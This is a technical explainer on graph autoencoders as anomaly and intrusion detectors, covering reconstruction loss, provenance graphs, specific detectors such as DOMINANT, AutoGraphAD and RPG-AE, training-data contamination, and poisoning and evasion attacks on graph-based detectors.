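# Graph autoencoders as anomaly detectors: reconstruction loss, embedding distance and their adversarial weaknesses

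## Graphs, autoencoders and learning what normal looks like

A graph autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a graph into vectors, one per node, and then rebuilds the graph from those vectors. It dates from 2016, when two researchers in Amsterdam used it to predict missing citations between scientific papers. It has since also been used for anomaly detection, which means finding the few cases in a dataset that do not fit the rest. *Deep Graph Anomaly Detection* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, lists financial fraud, spam and abusive accounts among the targets. Computer intrusions are another target.

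The method is appealing because it doesn't need examples of attacks for training. An engineer trains the network on benign data, meaning recorded activity assumed to contain no attack or fault, and then flags any activity that the trained network handles badly.

### A graph as two matrices

A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join pairs of them. In a provenance graph, the nodes are a computer's processes, files and network connections, and the edges are system events. Han, Pasquier and Seltzer (2018), in *Provenance-based Intrusion Detection*, describe provenance as a record of how digital objects came to be in their current state. For example, a web browser might read its settings file, connect to one network address, and write what it receives to a second file, the download. The resulting provenance graph has four nodes and three edges, all of which meet at the browser.

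The autoencoder receives this graph as two matrices. The adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix X has a row of numbers describing each node. In the simplest case, these numbers record only the node's type.

| Node | A: browser | A: settings | A: download | A: address | X: process | X: file | X: address |
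|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Settings file | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Download | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Network address | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This A is symmetric, so it doesn't distinguish a read from a write, and it omits the times of the events. Practical systems keep more information. For example, *MAGIC* (Jia, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), an intrusion detector that works on provenance graphs, gives every edge a direction and a label such as "execute" or "connect".

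### Message passing

Most neural networks take inputs of a fixed size in a fixed order. Graphs come in all sizes, and the order in which someone lists the nodes means nothing. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, set out the general way around this. Each node starts with its row of X as its vector. In every round, the network computes a message along each edge, adds up the messages that arrive at a node, and updates that node's vector:

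m_v = Σ M(h_v, h_w, e_vw), summed over the neighbours w of v

new h_v = U(h_v, m_v)

Here h_v is the current vector of node v, e_vw holds the features of the edge between v and w, and M and U are functions with trainable weights. The scheme works on graphs because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. If a task needs one vector for a whole graph, another function merges the node vectors, a step called pooling.

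Gilmer and colleagues wanted to predict properties of molecules, and they found that at least eight earlier models were special cases of this scheme. One of them is the graph convolution, which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, define layer by layer:

H(l+1) = φ( S · H(l) · W(l) ), where S = D^(−1/2) · (A + I) · D^(−1/2)

- H(l) is the matrix of node vectors after layer l, and H(0) is X.
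- W(l) is the matrix of trainable weights for that layer.
- φ is a simple nonlinear function, typically ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero.
- I is the identity matrix. Adding it to A gives every node an edge to itself, so that a node keeps some of its own information.
- D is a diagonal matrix that holds each node's degree, the number of its edges, with the added self-edge included.

For two joined nodes i and j, the entry of S is 1/√(dᵢdⱼ), where dᵢ and dⱼ are their degrees, so messages to and from a node with many edges get less weight.

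In the example, the browser has degree 4 and the other three nodes have degree 2. We use identity weight matrices, which change nothing, to isolate how information moves between nodes. The settings file starts as (0, 1, 0), which means "file". After one layer its vector is (0.354, 0.5, 0). The first number comes from the browser. The third number, for network addresses, is still zero because no edge joins the settings file to the address. The same layer changes the browser's vector to (0.25, 0.707, 0.354), where the third number comes from the address. The second layer passes part of this vector to the settings file, whose vector becomes (0.265, 0.5, 0.125), so its third number now includes information from the network address two hops away.

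In general, k layers carry information across k hops, and how much arrives depends on the nodes in between. If the browser had also touched ten other files, its degree would be 14, and the same trace would shrink from 1/8 to 1/28. Stacking many layers to reach further causes what Qiao and colleagues call oversmoothing, where repeated mixing makes the vectors of different nodes too similar to tell normal nodes from abnormal ones.

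### Encoder, decoder and loss

The graph autoencoder of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Variational Graph Auto-Encoders*, puts two of these layers to work as an encoder. In short form the encoder is Z = f(X, A), and in full it is

Z = S · ReLU(S · X · W₀) · W₁

Row i of Z, written zᵢ, is the node embedding of node i: the vector that the encoder computes from the node's features and its neighbourhood. Kipf and Welling used 16 numbers per node. Their decoder has no weights at all:

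Â = sigmoid(Z · Zᵀ), so that Âᵢⱼ = sigmoid(zᵢ · zⱼ)

The inner product zᵢ · zⱼ multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns the sum into a value between 0 and 1, which serves as the predicted probability of an edge. Long vectors that point the same way give a value near 1, vectors at right angles give exactly 0.5, and long vectors that point in opposite directions give a value near 0. Since zᵢ · zⱼ equals zⱼ · zᵢ, this decoder cannot represent the direction of an edge. Kipf and Welling assumed undirected graphs, but later papers such as *Gravity-Inspired Graph Autoencoders for Directed Link Prediction* (2019) handle directed ones.

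Training adjusts W₀ and W₁ until Â is close to A. There are two usual measures of closeness, and Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reconstruction-based Graph-Level Anomaly Detection*, write out both, summed over all pairs of nodes:

Cross-entropy: −Σ [ Aᵢⱼ ln Âᵢⱼ + (1 − Aᵢⱼ) ln(1 − Âᵢⱼ) ]

Squared error: Σ (Aᵢⱼ − Âᵢⱼ)²

With the identity weights from before, the decoder assigns a probability of 0.60 to the real edge between the browser and the settings file, and 0.58 to the non-existent edge between the two files. The cross-entropy is 0.51 for the real edge and 0.88 for the false one; the squared errors are 0.16 and 0.34. Training should raise the first probability and lower the second. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than squared error does. A real edge with a predicted probability of 0.01 adds 4.6 to the cross-entropy, while no pair can add more than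 1 to the squared error.

The second probability, that of an edge between the two files, cannot fall below 0.5. Both files have the same features and the same single neighbour, so the encoder gives them the same embedding whatever its weights, and the inner product of a vector with itself is never negative. An ordinary graph therefore keeps some error after any amount of training. More detailed features, such as one that separates settings from downloads, would fix this case. But some error on benign graphs is normal, so a detector has to compare a new graph's error with what benign graphs usually produce.

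Real graphs add the problem that most pairs of nodes have no edge between them. Cora, one of the citation networks that Kipf and Welling used, has 2,708 papers and 5,429 links, so roughly one pair of papers in 675 is linked. A model that predicted "no edge" every time would be right about 99.85% of pairs but would find none of the links. Kipf and Welling therefore gave the real edges extra weight in the loss.

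Their experiment tested link prediction, not anomaly detection. They removed some of the links, trained on the rest, and checked whether the decoder scored the removed links above randomly chosen unlinked pairs. On Cora it did so 91.0% of the time. Without the feature matrix X, the figure fell to 84.3%, about the same as the 84.6% reached by spectral clustering, an older method that uses only the links. Nearly all of the advantage over spectral clustering therefore came from X, and a model that describes each node only by its type may lose much of it. The test was also much easier than detecting an intrusion, because the removed links came from the same network as the training links.

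Two variants are common in the later literature. The variational version encodes each node as a Gaussian distribution, samples the embedding from it, and adds a loss term that keeps these distributions close to a standard Gaussian. The masked version hides some node features or edges during training and has the network reconstruct them. *Where to Mask (2024)* lists examples of both kinds of masking.

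The variational step seems to matter little for accuracy. In Kipf and Welling's results, it raised accuracy slightly on Cora (from 91.0% to 91.4%) and lowered it on Pubmed, another citation network (from 96.4% to 94.4%). Masking is more clearly relevant to anomaly detection. In *GraphMAE*, Hou, Dong and colleagues (2022) point out that an autoencoder trained to rebuild features can simply copy its input when the embedding has more numbers than the input does. Graphs are prone to this because their nodes often have few features. The browser example has three per node, while Kipf and Welling's embeddings have 16 numbers. A network that copies its input will rebuild anomalies as accurately as normal data, so its error can't be used to detect them. Hou and colleagues suggest hiding the features of about half the nodes so that the network can't copy them. They designed their model for classification,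 but Jia and colleagues later built MAGIC on it.

### From rebuilding to detecting

The method depends on the assumption that a model trained only on benign data should handle unfamiliar data worse. This is reasonable because the model has a limited number of weights, and training fits them to benign patterns.

Training doesn't guarantee that a graph autoencoder will reconstruct unfamiliar graphs poorly, because the loss covers only the training graphs. Kim and colleagues found that a graph autoencoder sometimes reconstructs an unfamiliar graph better than the graphs it was trained on, which they call the reconstruction flip.

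Intrusion detection also relies on the assumption, stated by Han and colleagues, that intrusions are highly correlated with abnormal behaviour. The correlation is imperfect. New office software is unfamiliar but harmless, and a thief who logs in with a stolen password and opens the files the owner opens every morning may leave a graph with nothing unfamiliar in it.

A detector gives each input an anomaly score based on how poorly the model handles it, then compares the score with a threshold to decide whether to raise an alarm. One score is the reconstruction error, the difference between the input graph and the decoder's output. Another is the embedding distance, which measures how far the input's embedding lies from the embeddings of benign data and doesn't need the decoder after training.

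Either score can apply to a node, an edge or a whole graph. In the browser example, an anomalous node might be a download with the features of a system program. An anomalous edge might connect the browser to a password file that browsers never open, even though the browser and the file are both ordinary. For an anomalous graph, Han and colleagues give the example of an insider who runs a script to collect documents and then sends them to another machine. Each step may be permitted on its own, but the chain from collection to transmission reveals the theft. Qiao and colleagues count subgraphs like this chain, which are groups of nodes and edges inside a larger graph, as a fourth kind of target.

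Jia and colleagues describe a malicious process called tcexec that scans the ports of other machines. A port scan can pass for normal system behaviour, but this process also came from the external network, read system information and connected to a public address, and the combination makes it suspicious. Message passing suits such cases because it includes information about a node's surroundings in its embedding. The drawback is that nodes are not independent samples. With a two-layer encoder, one strange edge alters the embeddings of ordinary nodes up to two hops away, and ordinary neighbours alter the embedding of a strange node.

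The level of detection also determines what training data is needed. Node and edge detection can work within a single large graph, while whole-graph detection needs many benign graphs for comparison. MAGIC can work at both levels, first flagging a suspicious batch of logs as a whole, then searching that batch for the malicious processes and files.

### When someone chooses the anomaly

An intruder, unlike a failing disk, may study the detector before acting. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine-learning systems by when they happen. In evasion, the attacker changes an input after deployment so that the trained model gets it wrong. In poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters data during training so that the resulting model is flawed. Anomalies can also slip into the benign training data by accident, which is called contamination and can do similar damage.

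Mimicry is a form of evasion in which an attacker adds benign-looking activity to malicious activity. The idea is older than graph neural networks. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes spammers who got past early filters by adding innocent words to their messages.

Dalvi and colleagues also explain why this problem differs from ordinary error. Standard learning methods assume that the process generating the data does not respond to the detector. Under that assumption, a detector that misses 1% of a fair sample of disk failures should miss about 1% of next year's, as long as disks keep failing for the same reasons. But if a detector misses 1% of attacks, an attacker who finds one of those attacks can use it every time, and the miss rate for that attacker is 100%. The detector and benign activity are unchanged, but the distribution of attacks has shifted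 because of the detector.

Regular retraining does not restore the assumption. Dalvi and colleagues note that methods that track drift allow the data to change over time, but do not allow the change to depend on the classifier. Retraining on recent activity can make matters worse, because an attacker's actions that passed as benign can enter the next training set.

In the formal model of Dalvi and colleagues, the attacker replaces an instance x with a disguised version A(x) only when the gain from evading detection exceeds the cost of the change. A spammer, for example, will not change an advertisement so much that it no longer sells anything. Defenders can hope to make disguise too difficult to be worthwhile, and the case for using graphs in security once relied heavily on that hope. Han and colleagues argued in 2018 that graphs make camouflage harder, and that the provenance graph of an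 intrusion must differ from that of legitimate activity if the recording is complete enough.

That may well be true of the recorded graph, but the detector scores only what the encoder receives. If an intruder made the browser write to its settings file instead of reading from it as usual, the event log would show the difference, but A and X in the table above would stay the same, and so would any score computed from them. Published results also often leave out attacks on the detector itself. Jia and colleagues report 97.26% precision (the share of alarms that were right) and 99.91% recall (the share of malicious entities found) for MAGIC, under a threat model that excludes poisoning and evasion.

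## Building the graph and training on benign data

Before training a graph autoencoder, an engineer has to decide what the nodes and edges represent, which features to keep and how much time each graph should cover. The detector cannot use any information that these choices leave out.

*MirGuard* (Sang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly typical pipeline for provenance graphs. Its intrusion detector reads Windows or Linux audit logs and reduces each event to four items: the process that acted, the file or network address it acted on, the time, and the event type. It then shrinks the graph to save computation, keeping one copy of any edge that repeats between the same two nodes within a short period and dropping nodes that have no edges. It describes the remaining nodes and edges only by their type.

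The graph doesn't record how often an event occurs, so a process that reads a password file once leaves the same edge as one that reads it a thousand times in a few seconds. A password file and a holiday photo are both of type "file", so the encoder can distinguish them only by their surroundings in the graph. The features also contain no timestamps, so the encoder can't determine whether a process read a document before or after it opened an external connection.

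Short time windows cut a slow attack into pieces that may each look harmless, but long ones dilute it. If the browser in the earlier example stays open all day and touches 2,000 files, the trace of the network address that reaches the settings file shrinks from 1/8 to about 1/4,000.

Two recent detectors answer these questions in nearly opposite ways. (The same questions come up when the nodes are language-model agents and the edges are messages.)

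### RPG-AE: edges from similarity

*RPG-AE* (Tauhid, Benabderrahmane and colleagues, 2026) links processes by how similarly they behave, not by recorded events. Each process is a node with a set of yes-or-no features (299 on Linux), each recording whether the process showed a particular behaviour. The method joins each process to the five others with the most similar features, which gives a k-nearest-neighbour graph with k = 5. It measures similarity by cosine distance, which compares the directions of two feature vectors.

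An edge means that two processes behave alike, so a malicious process and one it starts share an edge only if their features are similar. The rule also gives every process at least five neighbours, even a process that resembles nothing else on the machine. The adjacency matrix therefore mostly hides that process's isolation, which might have been the clearest sign of trouble. However, the features are much richer than a bare node type.

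Tauhid and colleagues train Kipf and Welling's network for 200 epochs to reconstruct the graph's edges. They describe no separate benign training set. They train on the graph of all processes, which may include malicious ones, so the method relies on attacks being rare.

They then add a bonus to the autoencoder's anomaly score. A standard data-mining algorithm, Apriori, finds combinations of features that occur in between 0.012% and 1.22% of processes. A process that shares such rare combinations with many others gets a larger bonus:

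final score = reconstruction score + 2 · (number of processes sharing a rare pattern with this one / the largest such number)

The data come from DARPA's Transparent Computing programme, a US defence research project that recorded staged attacks on four operating systems. The measure is nDCG, which reaches 1 when all the attack processes are at the top of the ranked list. The table also includes AVF, a simple method that scores each process by how common its feature values are.

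| System | Attack / benign processes | Graph model alone | With rare patterns | AVF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 8 / 17,569 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Windows | 25 / 247,160 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| BSD | 13 / 75,903 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Android | 9 / 102 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The combined system does well, but the graph model alone loses to AVF on three of the four systems. On Android it is no better than chance. By the usual formula, a random ordering of 111 processes with 9 attacks has an average nDCG of about 0.43. The rare patterns probably account for most of the combined system's performance. When Tauhid and colleagues raised the weight of the bonus from 2 to 10, which should overwhelm the autoencoder's contribution, nDCG only fell from 0.666 to 0.663.

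They also chose the weight by its performance on validation data, which requires known attacks. Each system has 8 to 25 attack processes, so the result can change noticeably if one or two of them move up the list.

### AutoGraphAD: connections as nodes

*AutoGraphAD* (Anyfantis and Barlet-Ros, 2025) builds a graph from network traffic in which each connection is a node, joined to the nodes of its IP addresses. The more obvious design would treat connections as edges between computers. Making them nodes lets the autoencoder reconstruct each connection's features as node features and give each connection its own score.

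The IP nodes contain only placeholder values, so the encoder can distinguish addresses only by the connections around them. The edges have no direction. Each graph covers 180 seconds of traffic and the windows don't overlap, so an attack that crosses a boundary is split between two graphs. In preprocessing, Anyfantis and Barlet-Ros merge rare protocols into one category, although a rare protocol may be what the detector should flag. They also divide each connection's vector of continuous features by its norm, which removes differences in scale, so a connection with ten times the packets, bytes and duration of another ends up with the same features.

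The model is a modified variational graph autoencoder that hides some node features and randomly drops some edges during training. A second graph network decodes the features of connection nodes, and an inner product with separate trainable weights for each edge type decodes the edges. The loss is the sum of an edge error, a feature error and the variational term from Kipf and Welling's model. The anomaly score uses the same three terms with different weights.

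Anyfantis and Barlet-Ros compared AutoGraphAD with Anomal-E on UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of network traffic with labelled attacks. Anomal-E is an older detector that trains a graph encoder and passes the embeddings to a conventional anomaly detector. With clean training data, AutoGraphAD reached 97.69% accuracy and a macro F1 of 84.23%, compared with 96.68% and 82.5% for the best version of Anomal-E, which uses a histogram method called HBOS. (Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the benign and attack classes.) AutoGraphAD also trained 4 to 12 times faster than the Anomal-E versions.

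AutoGraphAD had lower recall, also averaged over the two classes, at 87.98% against 98.28% for Anomal-E with HBOS. These figures are consistent with a test set in which about 3.4% of connections are attacks. In that case, AutoGraphAD found roughly 78% of the attacks and raised false alarms on about 1.6% of benign connections, while Anomal-E with HBOS found nearly all of the attacks and raised false alarms on about 3.4%. Which is better depends on how much trouble a false alarm causes. The comparison isn't fully unsupervised, because Anyfantis and Barlet-Ros used the labels to choose the score weights and to tune Anomal-E's detectors.

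### What the network has to rebuild

RPG-AE rebuilds only edges, while AutoGraphAD rebuilds edges and features. This choice affects which anomalies can produce an error. For example, if a download has the features of a system program but connects only to the browser, as downloads normally do, a network trained only on edges may predict that edge well and show little error. If the browser opens a password file, a network trained only on features can rebuild both nodes correctly and miss the unusual edge between them.

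Rebuilding both covers more cases, but then someone has to choose how much each error counts. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *ADA-GAD*, write the combined loss as

L = (1 − γ) · ‖A − Â‖² + γ · ‖X − X̂‖²

where X̂ is the rebuilt feature matrix, the double bars mean the sum of squared differences over all entries, and γ lies between 0 and 1. A poor γ can bury a useful signal under a noisy one, and without labelled anomalies there is no direct way to tune it.

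Masked training hides some nodes from the network, and GraphMAE computes its loss only on those nodes. AutoGraphAD adopts the masking but decodes every connection node, including the visible ones, so training still partly rewards copying the input.

Edge targets also need the extra weight on real edges that Kipf and Welling used. Take a graph of 100 nodes with 50 edges. It has 4,950 pairs of nodes, of which 4,900 have no edge. The usual weight is

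w = unlinked pairs / linked pairs = 4,900 / 50 = 98

so that the cross-entropy becomes −Σ [ w · Aᵢⱼ ln Âᵢⱼ + (1 − Aᵢⱼ) ln(1 − Âᵢⱼ) ]. Compare a model that has learned nothing with one that has learned something:

| Model | Loss without weighting | Loss with w = 98 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts 0.01 for every pair | 280 | 22,615 |
| Predicts 0.5 for real edges, 0.1 for other pairs | 551 | 3,913 |

Without the weight, the loss is lower for the first model, which can't tell an edge from a non-edge, but with it the loss is much lower for the second. The weight also stops the decoder's outputs from being literal probabilities. With w = 98, a pair with a 1% chance of an edge should get an output of about 0.5, so an engineer can't read 0.5 as an even chance of an edge.

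AutoGraphAD instead uses negative sampling, training the model on the real edges and a random sample of unlinked pairs. Some kind of sampling is almost unavoidable on large graphs. The Windows data in RPG-AE has about 247,000 processes, so a full matrix Â would have 61 billion entries. But most randomly chosen pairs are easy to classify, like a printer driver and an unrelated web page. Training therefore includes few pairs that look plausible but have no edge, which are closer to what an intruder would create.

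### When the benign data isn't clean

Everything so far assumes that the training data is benign. Danesh Pazho, Alinezhad Noghre and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Graph-based Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Distributed Systems*, point out that the people who prepare training data can easily miss anomalies in it. *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination* (2024) gives three causes of this contamination: misconfiguration, attacks already under way during collection, and deliberate manipulation.

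Training logs may already contain an attack in progress. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (2026), which evaluates provenance-based detectors in industrial settings, includes a case where detectors were trained on four days of logs and tested on one, and the training logs already contained malicious activity. Most of the detectors couldn't distinguish the attack from benign activity, though NodLink still raised alarms. The paper attributes this to both the training data and the stealth of the attack. Training on sandbox logs instead produced more correct alarms but also more false ones, because the sandbox data differed too much from the test data.

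He and colleagues describe two ways in which anomalies in the training data harm detection. In anomaly overfitting, the network learns to reconstruct the anomalies themselves, so their error is small and the detector misses them. The second is the homophily trap. Graph convolutions work best when linked nodes resemble each other, a property called homophily. An anomalous node distorts the embeddings of the normal nodes around it, which raises their errors and causes false alarms.

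To check this, He and colleagues took DOMINANT, a graph autoencoder with one decoder for edges and one for features, and trained it on three versions each of the citation networks Cora and CiteSeer, with none, half or all of the injected anomalies. They tested every model on the graph with all the anomalies. The model trained on the clean graph always did best, and removing even half of the anomalies from training helped.

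In practice nobody has the clean version, so the ADA-GAD method tries to approximate it. It needs a way to measure how anomalous a graph is without labels, and it uses

E = yᵀLy / yᵀy, with L = D − A

where y holds one number per node. The numerator equals the sum of (yᵢ − yⱼ)² over all edges, so E is large when linked nodes disagree. For three nodes in a row with values 1, 1 and 1, E is 0. With values 1, 1 and 5, it is 16/27, or about 0.59. He and colleagues compute E once for the node features and once for the node degrees, and add the results.

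Training then has two stages:

1. The method makes many randomly altered copies of the graph. Some have features replaced or erased, some have edges removed, and some have both changes within small subgraphs. It keeps only copies with a low enough anomaly measure and trains three autoencoders on them, one for each kind of alteration.
2. It freezes the three encoders, throws away their decoders and trains new decoders on the original graph. The errors of these new decoders become the anomaly scores. An extra loss term discourages the decoders from rebuilding every node equally well.

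The encoders therefore learn from cleaner graphs, but the final decoders are still trained on data that includes the anomalies. The next table gives the AUROC, the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal node. The third column shows ADA-GAD with random copies instead of selected ones.

| Dataset (anomalies / nodes) | DOMINANT | Random copies | ADA-GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
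| Cora (138 / 2,708) | 0.767 | 0.816 | 0.847 |
| Amazon (694 / 13,752) | 0.742 | 0.764 | 0.833 |
| Weibo (868 / 8,405) | 0.922 | 0.907 | 0.984 |
| Reddit (366 / 10,984) | 0.562 | 0.560 | 0.569 |
| Disney (6 / 124) | 0.529 | 0.686 | 0.700 |
| Books (28 / 1,418) | 0.401 | 0.618 | 0.652 |
| Enron (5 / 13,533) | 0.549 | 0.661 | 0.729 |

ADA-GAD beats DOMINANT on every dataset, though no method works well on Reddit. Its lead over the best rival on each dataset is smaller, between 0.002 and 0.06. On Disney, Books and Enron, random copies already gave most of the gain over DOMINANT, so selecting cleaner graphs was not the main reason for it. On Weibo, all of the gain came from selection.

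None of these datasets is a provenance graph, and the anomaly measure may not carry over to one. The measure counts disagreement between neighbours, so a malicious process that behaves like the processes around it adds nothing to the count, while a harmless backup program that touches every kind of file adds a lot.

AutoGraphAD seems much less sensitive to contamination than DOMINANT. Its macro F1 went from 84.23% with clean training data to 84.03% with 3.36% contamination and 83.36% with 5.76%. I would not read too much into that stability, because Anyfantis and Barlet-Ros used labels to pick the best variant and score weights for each level, and switched to a different variant at the highest level. At both contaminated levels, at least one version of Anomal-E had a higher F1.

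Other detectors are designed to tolerate anomalies in their training data. *DeNoise* (2025), which scores whole graphs, tries to separate the normal training graphs from the anomalous ones during training, then pulls the normal embeddings together and pushes the others away. Kim and colleagues also tested how contamination affects their own detector, MUSE.

### Deliberately poisoned training graphs

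Unlike accidental anomalies, an attacker's changes to the graph are optimized to do damage. *BinarizedAttack* (Zhu, Lai and colleagues, 2021) studied an attacker who knows the whole graph and can add or remove a limited number of edges before the detector fits its model. The main target was OddBall, a detector that fits a regression line to the number of nodes and edges around each node and flags nodes far from the line. On graphs of about 1,000 nodes, the attack changed fewer than 5% of edges and cut the total anomaly score of 10 or 30 chosen nodes by up to 90%. A more robust form of regression helped only slightly.

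The same altered graphs also affected two detectors that the attack wasn't designed for. One was GAL, a supervised graph neural network. On a Bitcoin trust network with 2% of edges changed, its predicted anomaly probabilities for the chosen nodes fell by about 26%, while its overall AUROC fell only from 0.72 to 0.65. Someone monitoring overall AUROC could mistake that drop for ordinary variation.

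Damaging a detector's overall performance takes many more changes. Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *From Bi-Level to One-Level*, tested six supervised detectors built on graph convolutions. On Cora, with at most 1% of edges changed, no AUROC fell by more than 0.07. With 20 to 25% changed, GEM dropped from 0.72 to 0.49, about chance level, while GraphSMOTE, the most resistant, dropped from 0.73 to 0.63. Few real attackers could change a fifth of a graph's edges, so the targeted attack is more worrying.

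Neither study tested a graph autoencoder. Autoencoders share the graph convolutions that the second study attacked, so they likely have some weakness to such attacks, but they learn from reconstruction rather than labels, so the numbers may not apply to them.

Direct evidence on autoencoders is more limited. Sang and colleagues implemented five types of attack across the training and detection phases, with MAGIC among the baselines. They report an average F1 above 96% and a drop in AUROC of less than 10% for their own detector, but these headline figures don't separate poisoning from changes made at test time. *SIGL* (2020), which uses an autoencoder to detect malicious software installers, also claims robustness to contaminated training data.

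Another option is to make the detector depend less on benign data. *Incorporating Gradients to Rules* (2024) presents CAPTAIN, which detects attacks with conservative rules and uses normal data only to reduce false alarms. Poisoned data can't erase the rules, although it could still train the system to suppress an alarm it should raise.

### Drift and retraining

Even a perfectly clean training set goes out of date as people install new software, change jobs and move files to new servers. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) describes this drift in network traffic as permanent and partly adversarial, changing both the attacks and the normal traffic. A detector trained only once will probably raise more and more false alarms. *METANOIA* (2025) criticizes most anomaly detectors for provenance graphs for not addressing drift.

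Retraining on recent data adds any attacks that the detector missed to the training set. Training only on activity below the alarm threshold doesn't keep them out. It also excludes new, harmless behaviour that caused false alarms, so that behaviour will keep causing them. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) cites a malware detector that updated itself and got worse as its own unverified labels entered the retraining data.

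Small, frequent updates don't avoid the problem. METANOIA is built on incremental learning, in which the model keeps learning from new logs, but it warns that adding incremental learning directly to existing detectors weakens their ability to find intrusions. An attacker who moves slowly enough could shift the model a little with each update.

Retraining is safer with human review, and some provenance-based systems retrain under human guidance. MAGIC's results with retraining appear below, with its distance-based score. When an analyst confirms that an alarm was false, the model can be retrained on the benign behaviour it had not learned. But analysts mostly look at alarms, so review does little about attacks that never raised one.

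Engineers can also hold recent logs back for several weeks before training on them, so that they have time to discover some of the intrusions. The model is then always several weeks out of date, which causes false alarms, but a delay of four days would not have been enough in the industrial case above. It also helps to keep a set of recorded attacks and score them with both the old and the new model before each update. If the new model scores them much lower, its training data may contain similar activity.

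## Scoring by reconstruction error

After training, the engineer freezes the autoencoder's weights and runs new activity through it. The reconstruction error, which was the training loss, is now the anomaly score.

Two nodes with embeddings (1, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.2) have an inner product of 1 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.9, which the sigmoid turns into a predicted edge probability of 0.711. The cross-entropy error is −ln 0.711 = 0.34 if the edge exists and −ln(1 − 0.711) = 1.24 if it doesn't.

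Suppose the two nodes are a browser and its settings file, and most benign edges have errors below 0.6. The real edge between them has an error of 0.34, which is typical of benign edges. If the browser then opens a password file whose embedding is (−2, −1), the inner product is −2.5, the predicted probability is 0.076, and the error is 2.58. This error is far above 0.6, so the detector should raise an alarm.

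A missing edge can also be a warning sign, for example when an antivirus program stops reading new downloads. But most pairs of nodes have no edge even on an ordinary day, so errors on missing edges are harder to use.

### DOMINANT: one score per node

An analyst usually wants to know which process or account to look at, and a node score answers that more directly than a list of edges. Ding, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Anomaly Detection on Attributed Networks*, introduced DOMINANT, the two-decoder model that He and colleagues later used in their contamination tests. Its score, as Zheng, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Generative and Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning for Graph Anomaly Detection*, describe it, is a weighted sum of a structure error and a feature error. With squared errors, it is

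score(i) = (1 − γ) · ‖aᵢ − âᵢ‖² + γ · ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖²

where aᵢ is node i's row of the adjacency matrix, xᵢ is its row of the feature matrix, and âᵢ and x̂ᵢ are the rebuilt rows. This is the combined loss from the previous section, restricted to one node. In a version of DOMINANT for the open-source library PyGOD, Liu, in *Source code for pygod.detector.dominant*, uses the mean of the node scores as the training loss. Training therefore lowers the score of every node in the graph, including the anomalies, and the method works only if the anomalies' scores fall less.

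Anomalous nodes are usually expected to have high reconstruction error because an autoencoder smooths away unusual patterns. Its embeddings have limited capacity, and graph convolution mixes each node with its neighbours, so the decoder tends to output what is typical for a neighbourhood. As a simple example, suppose the network reconstructs each node as the plain average of itself and its neighbours. A node with the value 5 and four neighbours with the value 1 is reconstructed as 9/5 = 1.8, a squared error of 10.24. If one of those neighbours has three other neighbours, all with the value 1, it is also reconstructed as 1.8, but its squared error is only 0.64. The anomalous node stands out, although it also raises the scores of the nodes around it.

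Smoothing also raises the error of benign nodes that differ from their neighbours, and such nodes are normal in a provenance graph. In the four-node browser example, the browser's neighbours are two files and a network address. A plain average of all four nodes would rebuild the browser as half file, a quarter process and a quarter address. Trained weights can correct this for patterns that are common in the benign data, but they may also reconstruct some anomalies well.

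Zheng and colleagues object that methods like DOMINANT rebuild the whole graph for every node, although whether a node is normal depends mainly on its surroundings. Their alternative, SL-GAD, samples two small subgraphs around a node, hides the node's own features and predicts them from the rest. Hiding the features prevents the model from copying them, the same problem that masked training addresses. SL-GAD adds a second score from a network that compares the node directly with its surroundings. They report that it beat earlier methods by a large margin on six datasets.

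The weight γ can change the order in which DOMINANT ranks two nodes. In this example, a backup program has unusual connections and a download has unusual features:

| Node | Structure error | Feature error | Score, γ = 0.5 | Score, γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup program | 4 | 1 | 2.50 | 1.90 |
| Download | 2 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2.35 |

The order reverses at γ = 2 / (2 + 1.5) = 0.57, where 2 is the gap between the structure errors and 1.5 is the gap between the feature errors. The order can reverse only when one node has the larger structure error and the other has the larger feature error. If the backup program had the larger error on both, it would rank first at every γ between 0 and 1.

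Liu sets γ to 0.5 by default, which doesn't give the two errors equal influence because they have different scales. The structure error has one term for every other node in the graph, while the feature error has one term per feature. Suppose a node has five edges in a graph of 1,000 nodes, and the decoder gives 0.711 to each real edge and 0.1 to each of the 994 unlinked pairs. The squared errors add up to about 0.4 for the real edges and 9.9 for the unlinked pairs. One very strange edge, such as the browser's edge to the password file, adds only about 0.85, or 8% of the total. Dividing each error by its typical value on benign data before weighting would make γ easier to interpret, but it wouldn't make the strange edge stand out more within the structure error.

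### SIGL: scoring software installations

In 2017, attackers put malware into the official installer of CCleaner, a popular program for removing unused files, and 2.27 million users downloaded it. Checking where an installer came from doesn't catch this kind of attack. *SIGL*, from 2020, instead analyzes what the installer does while it runs.

An installation has a clear beginning and end, so its graph is small enough to process whole. SIGL starts at the installed program and works backwards through the audit log to the download, collecting the processes, files and network connections involved. It describes each node by adding up vectors for the parts of its path name, which it learns with a language method called word2vec. Two system libraries in the same folder therefore get similar features, and a temporary file with a random name still gets useful ones.

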